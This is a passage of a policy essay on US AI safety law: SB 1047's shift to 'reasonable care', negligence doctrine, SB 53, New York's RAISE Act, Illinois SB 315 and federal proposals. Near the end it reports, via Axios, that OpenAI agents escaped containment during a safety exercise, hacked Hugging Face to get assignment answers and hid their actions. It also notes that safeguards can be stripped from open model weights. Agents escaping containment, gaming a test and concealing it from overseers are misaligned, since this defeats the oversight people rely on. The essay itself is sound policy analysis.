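Other opponents argued that the bill demanded a guarantee. The *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused" before training began. According to Brookings, researchers at Caltech wrote in a letter that the required degree of confidence was "virtually impossible".

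When the Caltech letter came out, the bill already defined reasonable assurance as something less than full or practical certainty. The bill's critics would have been right if it had demanded a guarantee, because developers have trouble drawing out everything a large model can do, and nobody can list every use that millions of people will find for one. Brookings counts the claim that the bill required a guarantee among the misrepresentations of the bill, and thinks the claim probably helped to get the phrase "reasonable assurance" removed.

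The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a narrower and better argument in an August 2 letter to Wiener. It objected that company officers would have to swear to inherently imprecise judgments, such as the size of the harms a model might reasonably cause, and could face criminal charges for leaving out some dire possibility "regardless of likelihood". The fear of prosecution seems exaggerated. Wiener had written in his own letter that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Perjury in California requires a person to willfully state as true something they know to be false, which the firm largely accepted in its letter.

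Andreessen Horowitz was more convincing when it argued that cautious lawyers would advise their clients to list every risk they could think of. The state would learn very little from a certificate that listed everything. The firm cited research on financial reporting which found that, past a certain point, more disclosure is associated with worse decisions by analysts. It also complained that companies and auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to use. The definition of reasonable assurance doesn't solve that problem, because a developer could know that it didn't need certainty without knowing whether it had done enough.

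The most serious doubt about feasibility came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported the bill. A developer's assurance had to cover modified copies of its model as well as the original, including copies that others had fine-tuned, or trained further on new data. The committee wrote of the developer's responsibility for these copies, "It is not clear that this is possible." The original developer remained responsible until the extra training reached 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30 percent of the computing threshold for a covered model.

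Its own figures show why. OpenAI said that its models' behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). GPT-4, then one of the most capable models, was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications. On those numbers, a model's behavior can start to change after fine-tuning on about one 65-millionth as much text as its original training used. The committee responded by letting the Frontier Model Division change the thresholds starting in 2027, which would have left the problem in place for at least the first two years.

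How much this mattered would have depended on whether the developer published its weights. A developer that keeps them on its own computers can control who fine-tunes the model, watch for misuse and withdraw access, so its safeguards can be quite effective. Safeguards on published weights are much less effective because users can remove them. Brookings notes that in 2024 a determined person could strip them from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that wanted to publish a model would therefore have needed reasonable assurance that the model lacked the dangerous ability altogether, or that nobody could restore it with modest effort. Ordinary testing might have been enough for a model well short of that ability, but the developer of a model close to it might have had to keep the weights private to obtain that assurance.

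## Reasonable care and the August 2024 amendments

In amendments announced on August 15, 2024, Senator Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout SB 1047. This shifted the standard from evidence to conduct. A developer could give reasonable assurance only if it knew enough about its model, but it can take reasonable care by doing everything a sensible company would do, even if nobody can be sure how the model will behave. The same amendments also limited the state's power to penalize a developer before anyone was hurt, which probably mattered more than the change in wording.

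### What a negligence suit has to prove

Reasonable care is the standard of negligence law, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that deals with careless injury. H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter in an online casebook, quotes California's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill". The state's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), requires a plaintiff to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

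A defendant is negligent if it owed a duty to take care and breached that duty. The judge decides whether the duty exists, and the jury normally decides whether the defendant breached it. A landlord, for example, has a duty to keep the stairs safe and breaches it by ignoring complaints about a loose step. The landlord is liable if the loose step causes a tenant to fall and break a leg, but not if the tenant fainted and would have fallen on any staircase.

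Foreseeability affects both the judge's decision and the jury's. The judge considers whether the general kind of carelessness at issue is likely to lead to the kind of harm that occurred, while the jury considers whether this defendant should have foreseen the danger. The jury may also consider foreseeability when it decides whether the breach legally caused the injury.

### Hand's barge and Hand's tugs

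Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, wrote two of the best-known opinions on how much care is reasonable, both in cases involving boats.

In January 1944, workers from a tug in New York Harbor adjusted the ropes of the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour. It broke loose along with five other barges, a tanker's propeller tore a hole in it, and it sank. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. If he had been aboard, he could have found the leak and called two nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat.

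Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving her unattended. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

Say an attendant costs $10 a day, the barge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking loose that day, and the damage would be $25,000. The expected loss is $25, so leaving her unattended is negligent. At a quiet pier where the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $2.50 and the owner may save the $10. (This assumes that the attendant would prevent the whole loss. If he would prevent only half of it, only half counts.)

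These numbers are invented, and Hand didn't assign numbers to his variables. He held only that, in a harbor crowded with wartime traffic, it was fair to expect an attendant to be aboard during daylight working hours unless he had an excuse. The owner therefore had to bear part of the cost of the sinking.

Fifteen years earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) had considered whether a company can defend itself by showing that it followed common industry practice. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed a forecast of strengthening wind. Four other tows had already taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater.

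Only one towing line equipped its tugs with radio receivers. Hand held the two tugs liable anyway, because a good set cost little and offered great protection. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what is required. He didn't need to go that far to decide the case because, as he noted, some tugs had radios and some didn't, so there was no settled custom. California law similarly treats custom as relevant evidence that does not necessarily decide the question.

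*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) applies the tugboat case to AI. It argues that because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, voluntary standards such as NIST's risk management framework may already carry legal weight. That seems right if "weight" means evidence. A jury could take a published standard as a sign of what careful developers do, but a developer that followed it could still lose, just as a tug owner could lose after doing what most of its competitors did.

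### How much cost counts

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, lists three primary factors for judging negligence: how likely harm is, how severe it would be, and how burdensome the precautions are. Hand's formula uses the same factors but multiplies likelihood by severity.

Courts rarely do the multiplication either. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, counts only eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test in five decades as a judge, and argues that he never decided a negligence question by it. Standard jury instructions almost never include it. From 1947 to July 2002, state courts cited *Carroll Towing* 49 times. Wright thinks courts mostly ask whether it was fair for the defendant to impose the risk. People generally believe it is wrong to put others in substantial danger for private profit, even when the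 profit is larger than the expected loss. Juries often award punitive damages against companies that seem to have done so.

The citation counts are good evidence that courts don't treat negligence as arithmetic, but weaker evidence that cost doesn't matter, because jurors can weigh the burden of a precaution against the danger without using a formula. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se*, California courts weigh the benefits and burdens of precautions when they decide whether to excuse someone who broke a safety statute. Wright himself leaves some room for cost. In his reading, the first Restatement was meant to tolerate a risk that remained after people had reduced it as far as feasible, provided that the benefit clearly outweighed it.

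The practical disagreement is over how far cost can excuse a company. Under Hand's formula, a developer could skip a $50 million safeguard that would prevent only $40 million of expected harm. A jury that reasoned as Wright describes might still hold the developer liable, particularly if the developer had written the calculation down.

On either view, cost can help determine what reasonable care requires, but not what adequate protection requires. A developer accused of negligence can argue that a precaution was too burdensome, whereas the NRC cannot accept that argument from a plant that falls short of adequate protection. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) makes a similar contrast in *Guide to SB 1047* but picks the wrong nuclear rule. He compares reasonable care with the requirement to achieve as much safety as reasonably possible, which he says does not balance costs against benefits.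 That sounds like ALARA, the rule on radiation doses, which does take cost into account.

A standard that weighs the cost of precautions can still be demanding when the possible loss is very large. Under Hand's formula, a precaution that lowers the chance of a $500 million disaster by one percentage point is worth $5 million.

### The final text

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied the new phrase to both the developer's plan and its later conduct. The safety and security protocol had to contain measures that would satisfy the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to include a testing procedure for evaluating that risk with reasonable care. Before release, the developer had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" and to make the model's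 actions traceable. Several other duties were not qualified by reasonable care, including requirements to publish the protocol, hire an auditor and be able to shut the model down.

Much like the June draft's factors for jury instructions, the final text listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive" in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
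- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol
- how the protocol and the developer's use of it measured up against those of other companies with models of similar power
- how well and how thoroughly it had studied, recorded, assessed and controlled the risks of critical harm

The comparison with other developers made industry custom relevant, and the words "not conclusive" preserved Hand's rule that custom is not a complete defense. That rule matters in an industry where only a few companies train the largest models. If they all cut their testing to two weeks to keep up with one another, each could truthfully say that its protocol was comparable to the others', but a court could still find that all of them had tested too little.

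The amendments kept the ban on dangerous releases. A developer could not release a covered model, or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. That clause doesn't mention reasonable care. Read literally, it would apply to a developer that tested diligently but missed a danger nobody knew how to detect.

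A court would probably have been more lenient. Under the first two Restatements, which Wright quotes, a risk is unreasonable when a reasonable person would recognize it and it outweighs "what the law regards as the utility of the act", so a danger that no reasonable developer could have recognized would not qualify. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, written by the bill's supporters, gives a circular definition of unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable".

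Much would have depended on which benefits the court weighed against the risk. The old Restatements refer to the utility of an act "or of the particular manner in which it is done". If the court counted everything the model could do for its users, a very useful model could have justified considerable risk. If it counted only the benefit of releasing the model now instead of after another month of tests, or of publishing the weights instead of keeping them private, the benefit would have been much smaller and the same risk harder to defend.

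SB 1047's definition of critical harm would have excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so only the danger added by the model would have counted. Nathan Calvin, who worked for a sponsor of the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that this exception would not have covered a model that pieced together obscure virology papers so that someone could build a bioweapon.

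The new wording in August changed what a developer had to do to discover and reduce risk. It did not raise the level of risk the bill allowed, because the June draft had the same ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk.

### What Anthropic asked for, and what it got

Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23 that it would support the bill only with amendments. It objected that the state could sue a company for large penalties when no harm had occurred, merely because the company's tests did not provide "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this might make sense in a mature industry, but that best practices in AI safety were still a matter of original research. As an example, it said its senior staff had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities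 the first time they applied it to a product. The company saw a substantial risk that the bill and the state's agencies would be wrong about what works.

It proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol, but the state would not dictate or enforce its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against a company that failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care", and a developer whose poor protocol had contributed to the disaster would share liability.

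Anthropic would have had to comply with the bill, so it had an interest in lighter enforcement. But it also conceded that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage these risks, which suggests that avoiding regulation was not its only aim.

Anthropic wanted courts to judge reasonable care after a catastrophe. Its letter did not ask the legislature to replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. The final bill made reasonable care a continuing duty that began before training, and required auditors to check it every year.

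Calvin explains the new wording differently. He writes that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm, so the sponsors chose the most common standard in tort law, which also made it clearer that the bill was about testing and reducing risk. Opponents who treated the old phrase as a guarantee probably added to the pressure, as Brookings suggested. In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) reported for TechCrunch that Wiener said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others. These explanations are compatible, but the unpredictability Calvin cites is also a reason to ask for more evidence before release, because careful developers may still release dangerous models.

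On August 21 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. It liked the requirement to publish a protocol and be honest about it, and the link between a protocol's quality and the developer's liability. It still worried that auditors would have to measure compliance with vague language about "reasonable care", and that the Attorney General could ask a court for orders before any harm had occurred. The legislature had kept several provisions that Anthropic wanted to remove or soften, including customer checks by companies that rent out computing power and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic would have extended that deadline to 15 days.

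### The change in enforcement

The August amendments did much more than change a phrase.

| Subject | Before August | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Provide reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Take reasonable care against unreasonable risk |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned |
| Large penalties on developers | Possible without any harm | Only for a violation that caused harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
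| Court orders | Bill named shutdown and deletion of a model as possible orders | Ordinary injunctions |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | Existing law on false documents |
| State body | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
| Protocol | Filed with the Division | Published with redactions, with a copy to the Attorney General |

The bill's text allowed penalties for a violation that caused any death, bodily injury, property damage or theft. If poor security had let a foreign government steal a model's weights, for example, the Attorney General could have argued that the violation had caused a theft, and sought a penalty before anyone misused the model. Brookings and Mowshowitz both describe a stricter limit on penalties that required critical harm or, in Brookings' version, at least an imminent danger of it.

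Injunctions, court orders to do or stop doing something, remained available for any violation, which is what worried Anthropic in August. But Calvin points out that California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The Attorney General could have gone to court early but would have needed a strong case.

An injunction is also a weaker incentive than a fine. It can force a developer to improve its tests, but the developer pays no penalty for having neglected them, so it loses little by waiting until the state objects. An order to withdraw a model comes too late if the developer has already published the weights.

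If the legislature had kept "reasonable assurance" and only limited penalties, a developer with thin evidence of safety could have released its model and, without harm or an imminent threat, faced at most an injunction. If it had instead adopted "reasonable care" and kept the old penalties, the Attorney General could have fined a developer for sloppy testing even if the model had caused no harm. The second bill would have put more pressure on a careless company, even though its standard sounds weaker. Brookings calls the limit on enforcement the most significant amendment, and Mowshowitz calls it "a huge change" and "rather scary" given the size of the possible harms. They are right about its importance, though both describe the limit as a little stricter than it was.

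For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the fines were limited to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. After a catastrophe, the state could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which might have been far larger than the fines. But a careless developer whose model happened to cause no harm would never have owed damages, so without the fines its carelessness might have cost it nothing.

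Anthropic answered that liability for actual catastrophes gives companies a direct reason to prevent them and lets them use their own knowledge of a fast-changing technology. Companies that doubted the risks could ignore them "at their own peril", it said, but much of that peril would fall on other people. The threat of damages also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, the problem Judge Williams raised about reactor owners in 1987. A disaster with mass casualties could easily bankrupt a developer and leave most victims uncompensated.

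The new wording would still have had some effect before any harm occurred, mainly through the yearly audits and any request for an injunction. Under the June text, an auditor would have had to judge whether the developer's tests gave enough evidence of safety. Under the final text, the auditor would have had to judge whether the developer had been careful, and could have approved tests that left a lot of doubt if nobody knew how to do better.

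### Was the new standard weaker, clearer or neither?

Brookings concludes that the change probably meant less rigorous safety but more legal certainty. The loss of rigor is greatest where the science is weak. The two standards give much the same result when tests are good, because a careful developer will usually have good evidence too. But if the available tests are poor, a developer can use the best of them and still know little about its model, so it can take reasonable care without being able to give reasonable assurance. Anthropic described AI safety in 2024 as a field with this problem. The ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk would have covered part of the gap, but the Attorney General would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, which is difficult with poor evidence.

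Reasonable care offers a modest gain in certainty. Courts have applied it for hundreds of years, as Brookings notes, so lawyers know what questions a court will ask. They know much less about how a court would answer those questions for AI, because the precedents are about barges, cars and staircases. In one of the California decisions that accompany the standard jury instruction, the court observed that ordinary care in one case "might be negligence in another".

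Brookings, Anthropic and the bill's supporters all argued that SB 1047 mostly clarified duties that developers already had under tort law. This is only partly true. According to the Judicial Council, a defendant in California generally has no duty to protect people from a third party's conduct unless there is a special relationship. A terrorist who uses a model to plan an attack is a third party. The victims could argue that the developer itself had put them in danger, which is another basis for a duty, but they would first have to persuade a judge. SB 1047 would have explicitly required developers to guard against this kind of misuse.

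In its July letter, Anthropic argued that the duty was justified because a developer can train its model to refuse to help plan an attack. Courts would not blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan one, it reasoned, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent that. Anthropic therefore described the bill as mostly "strengthening and clarifying" tort law, though "strengthening" is the more accurate word on this point.

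SB 1047 may also have covered losses that tort law leaves out. In a 2019 case about a gas leak, California's Supreme Court held that the gas company had no duty to guard against purely economic losses, meaning financial losses without injury or property damage. A cyberattack that closed the state's ports for a week could cost businesses $500 million in such losses. The bill counted $500 million of "damage" from an attack on critical infrastructure as a critical harm, without limiting the word to physical damage. A developer could also have violated SB 1047 without hurting anyone, whereas a negligence suit requires a plaintiff who has suffered harm.

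Another complaint was that "reasonable care" was still too vague. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, admits that the phrase means "whatever judges and juries decide it means", but he could not think of a better practical alternative. The bill's four considerations would have helped a little, but they had no weights, and none specified how good a protocol had to be. With no court decisions on frontier models to follow, auditors would have been the first to decide what the phrase meant in practice, under rules from the Government Operations Agency. Anthropic thought this could produce either clear standards or audits that missed the main safety issues, depending on how well the agency did it.

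A more exact standard would have had to specify which tests a developer must run and which results are good enough. Anthropic had asked California in 2024 not to write such prescriptive rules. It thought they might start to make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years (August 2026 to August 2027).

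## What later AI laws require instead

Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 had little to do with the choice between reasonable assurance and reasonable care, and his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) mentions neither phrase. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also thought it would burden large models even when they did trivial work, because it ignored whether a system handled sensitive data, made critical decisions or ran in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

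Newsom agreed with Senator Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener said in a statement that Newsom's veto left the public relying on the companies' own promises, and that "voluntary commitments from industry are not enforceable".

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations and also applies regardless of the setting in which people use a model, so neither feature by itself can have kept him from signing the earlier bill. The bigger change is in the requirements, because SB 53 lets a company decide what to promise and then makes those promises enforceable. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and none of the three sets a minimum level of safety for a model.

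### California: write a plan and follow it

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the point at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards the company then applies, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of models used only internally. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

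The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition identifies the dangers that a framework must address, but does not limit how much risk is allowed. The developer chooses its own thresholds and reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" itself. The act comes closest to a duty of care in its opening findings, where the legislature observes that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". Findings explain why legislators acted and do not by themselves create legal obligations.

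Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, argues that under SB 53 a company could publish a framework amounting to "we do essentially nothing". That probably goes a little too far, because the act defines a framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a court could hold that a document declining to do any of this is not a framework. But ARI's basic point is right, since a company could avoid that objection with a thin, vague or ineffective protocol.

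A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore drop an inconvenient promise and explain why up to a month later.

However, the state can act before anyone is hurt. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or doesn't report a serious incident. Unlike the large penalties in the final SB 1047, none of these depends on harm. But they are small, since $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company with enough revenue to owe a penalty.

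SB 53 is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents, but it omits Anthropic's proposed clause tying a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol. It preserves existing law, so victims can still sue for negligence and use a developer's poor framework as evidence.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom, in his signing statement, called the law a blueprint for other states. New York soon modeled its own law on SB 53 instead of keeping the stricter one its legislature had already passed.

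### New York: the ban that did not survive

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a safety standard. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model, and could not deploy the model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from certain criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

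This was similar to the ban in SB 1047 but had stronger enforcement. The state could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, even if no one had been hurt, and could ask a court for an injunction. "Deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for training, testing and legal compliance.

The text contained neither "reasonable assurance" nor "reasonable care", but it still relied on negligence law. If a terrorist misused a model, for example, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and better design, security or procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A court would probably have applied negligence law to "unreasonable risk" too, and let the developer argue about the burden of further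 precautions.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the amendment in the New York State Senate (2026) on January 8, and it became law that spring. The amendment repeals the entire article and replaces it with text taken largely from SB 53.

The amendment removed the deployment ban, as *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, confirms. It also removed the duty to implement appropriate safeguards and the express power to seek an injunction. The maximum penalties are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Cooley also says the amendment removed a yearly outside audit, but the text that passed in June 2025 contains no such requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE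 Act)* places the audit in the bill as introduced, so legislators must have dropped it before the vote.

Under a new prohibition in the amended law, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. Although the requirement resembles licensing, it does not restrict which models a company can release once it has filed and paid. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

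New York's law is still somewhat stricter than California's. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, and must report a serious incident within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law, including further reporting requirements. The office probably could not use this power to set a minimum level of safety, because the law itself does not set one.

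The duties take effect on January 1, 2027. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, they add to a developer's duties under other law, so a company that files every document on time can still face a negligence suit.

### Illinois: what the auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, copies most of the California model and adds a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, to check that a company follows its own framework. Neither California nor New York requires such an outside check. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as part of a shift from disclosure toward verification.

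The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks. That section requires the developer to publish a framework on the ten subjects, follow it, publish reports on new models and tell the truth about all this. The auditor therefore checks the developer's conduct against both the statute's disclosure rules and the developer's own promises.

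Suppose a company's framework commits it to spend two weeks testing whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and to delay release if more than 5 percent of attempts succeed. The auditor should report a material deviation if the testers stopped after eight days. But if they worked the full two weeks and 4 percent of attempts succeeded, the auditor can report compliance, even if every expert on the subject finds that rate alarming. The act calls for recommendations on improving compliance, but not on improving the framework.

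The audit is more thorough in one respect, because the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real authority. A written framework can look excellent even if the person responsible for it has no power to delay a launch, and an outsider would not learn this from the company's published documents.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as it would have under SB 1047. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The penalties match New York's, and skipping the audit is a violation. A bad report carries no separate penalty, though it would help the Attorney General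 prove that the developer broke its framework.

Auditors must work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards", which in finance call for reasonable assurance. California removed that phrase from SB 1047, but it might return in Illinois through these standards. It would then describe how sure an auditor must be that a developer kept its promises, not how sure anyone is that the model is safe.

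The five questions about a safety standard get these answers:

| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk is allowed? | Developer sets its own thresholds | No "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Developer sets its own thresholds | Developer sets its own thresholds |
| How much confidence? | Developer chooses | Not stated | Developer chooses | Developer chooses |
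| Does cost count? | Developer may weigh it | Not stated, but probably yes | Developer may weigh it | Developer may weigh it |
| Who decides? | Developer | Developer at first, then a court | Developer | Developer, with an auditor checking compliance |
| When can the state penalize? | Once a duty is broken, with or without harm | Once a duty is broken, with or without harm | Once a duty is broken, with or without harm | Once a duty is broken, with or without harm |

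### Proposals for a minimum standard

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 plan for federal legislation, is the most developed proposal to set a minimum. It would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would still write their own frameworks, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for their contents. The standards would cover five dangers: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of control, and the automation of AI research.

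ARI distinguishes between two kinds of check that the state laws don't separate. "Compliance assurance" is a check that the developer follows its framework, which is what an Illinois auditor does, while "adequacy assurance" is a check that the framework is good enough. Accredited private firms could eventually help with compliance, because the government probably couldn't keep up with the volume of work, but the government would never delegate the judgment of adequacy.

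Under this plan, senior officials could also order a developer to halt a model's development or release, or to recall it, if the standards failed to anticipate some severe danger. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI also says that development or deployment should stop while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. Unresolved doubt would then count against the developer, as it does in nuclear licensing but did not under SB 1047.

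Of these measures, the blueprint comes closest to nuclear law. A public regulator would decide what is adequate, and the statute would leave most of the content to that regulator. But the blueprint does not require a license for each model and, unlike nuclear law, it would let the regulator relax a technical requirement as the science improved only if the public was never exposed to "lower safety margins" than before. An AI regulator under ARI's rule would have to show that the margin had not shrunk, which would be difficult without an agreed way to measure it, whereas the NRC can drop a requirement without saying whether it was part of adequate protection.

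ARI does not say whether the regulator could consider cost. It writes that "proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it", and a regulator could easily treat a very expensive safeguard as infeasible. If Congress adopted that language unchanged, the first lawsuit might well be about the same question the D.C. Circuit decided for nuclear plants in 1987.

According to ARI's blueprint, the Trump administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, some developers already effectively need an official's consent before release, but they have no standard to meet and no finding to challenge. Even a vague statutory word such as "adequate" would be an improvement, because a court could review how officials applied it.

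In New York, Gounardes has tried to restore part of what the amendment removed. His bill of May 15, 2026 (New York State Senate 2026), which went to the Committee on Internet and Technology, would require the new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The wording resembles the old deployment ban, but the standard would apply to a company's plan rather than to the release of a particular model. A regulator would define "unreasonable" and review the rules every year, instead of a court deciding after the fact. Another of his bills in the New York State Senate provides for outside verification that a developer complies with its own framework. Together the two bills would cover both checks that ARI distinguishes.

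In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary arrangement in which private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits over what customers do with their models. This would give companies a reason to accept a demanding standard without requiring legislators to write one. But certifiers need clients, and a lenient certifier may attract more of them.

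ARI's plan would allow private verifiers, but passing an examination would never protect a developer from liability. To keep verifiers honest, it would route their fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer, and eventually have the government assign one of the two verifiers for each kind of danger. Ball's plan needs such safeguards even more, because under it a mistaken certificate would also weaken victims' claims.

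### A ban on superintelligence

A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has safety rules in place. Sanders's office announced the bill on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract. It has not become law.

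*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". It also includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban on such systems would not depend on how much risk is reasonable, because neither safeguards nor benefits would make them legal.

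Under a ban, the argument would shift to the definition of what is banned. By some measures, AI models already match people at a broad range of tasks, so a strict judge might apply the ban to products now on sale, while a lenient one might apply it to nothing that exists. Someone would also have to decide how much certainty to require that a half-trained model will not meet the definition. SB 1047's first draft had the same problem with hazardous capabilities.

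The temporary pause is closer to nuclear licensing because advanced development would have to wait until the regulator had both rules and a process for reviewing models. How strict the system would be depends on the standard the regulator then applied.

Sanders's announcement cited an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. When an incident like this kills or injures nobody and does limited damage, SB 53 requires the developer to report it only if a model deceived the developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even then, the developer need not report it if the deception took place in an evaluation "designed to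 elicit this behavior". A company's lawyers could dispute each of these points.

### Disclosure or a minimum standard?

Supporters of disclosure can argue that nobody yet knows what a good standard would be. If a legislature had written the best tests of 2024 into law, developers might have had to keep running them long after better ones existed. If companies publish their methods and results, outsiders can compare them and regulators can learn which methods work. This argument fits Newsom's demand for empirical evidence, and SB 53's findings make a similar case for "a robust and transparent evidence environment".

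Disclosure rules are also easier to enforce. A company's logs and emails will usually show whether it ran the test it promised, so the Attorney General can act on a broken promise early and with some confidence of winning. The Attorney General is less likely to accuse a developer of misjudging a risk, because each side can hire respectable experts to argue over whether a model poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

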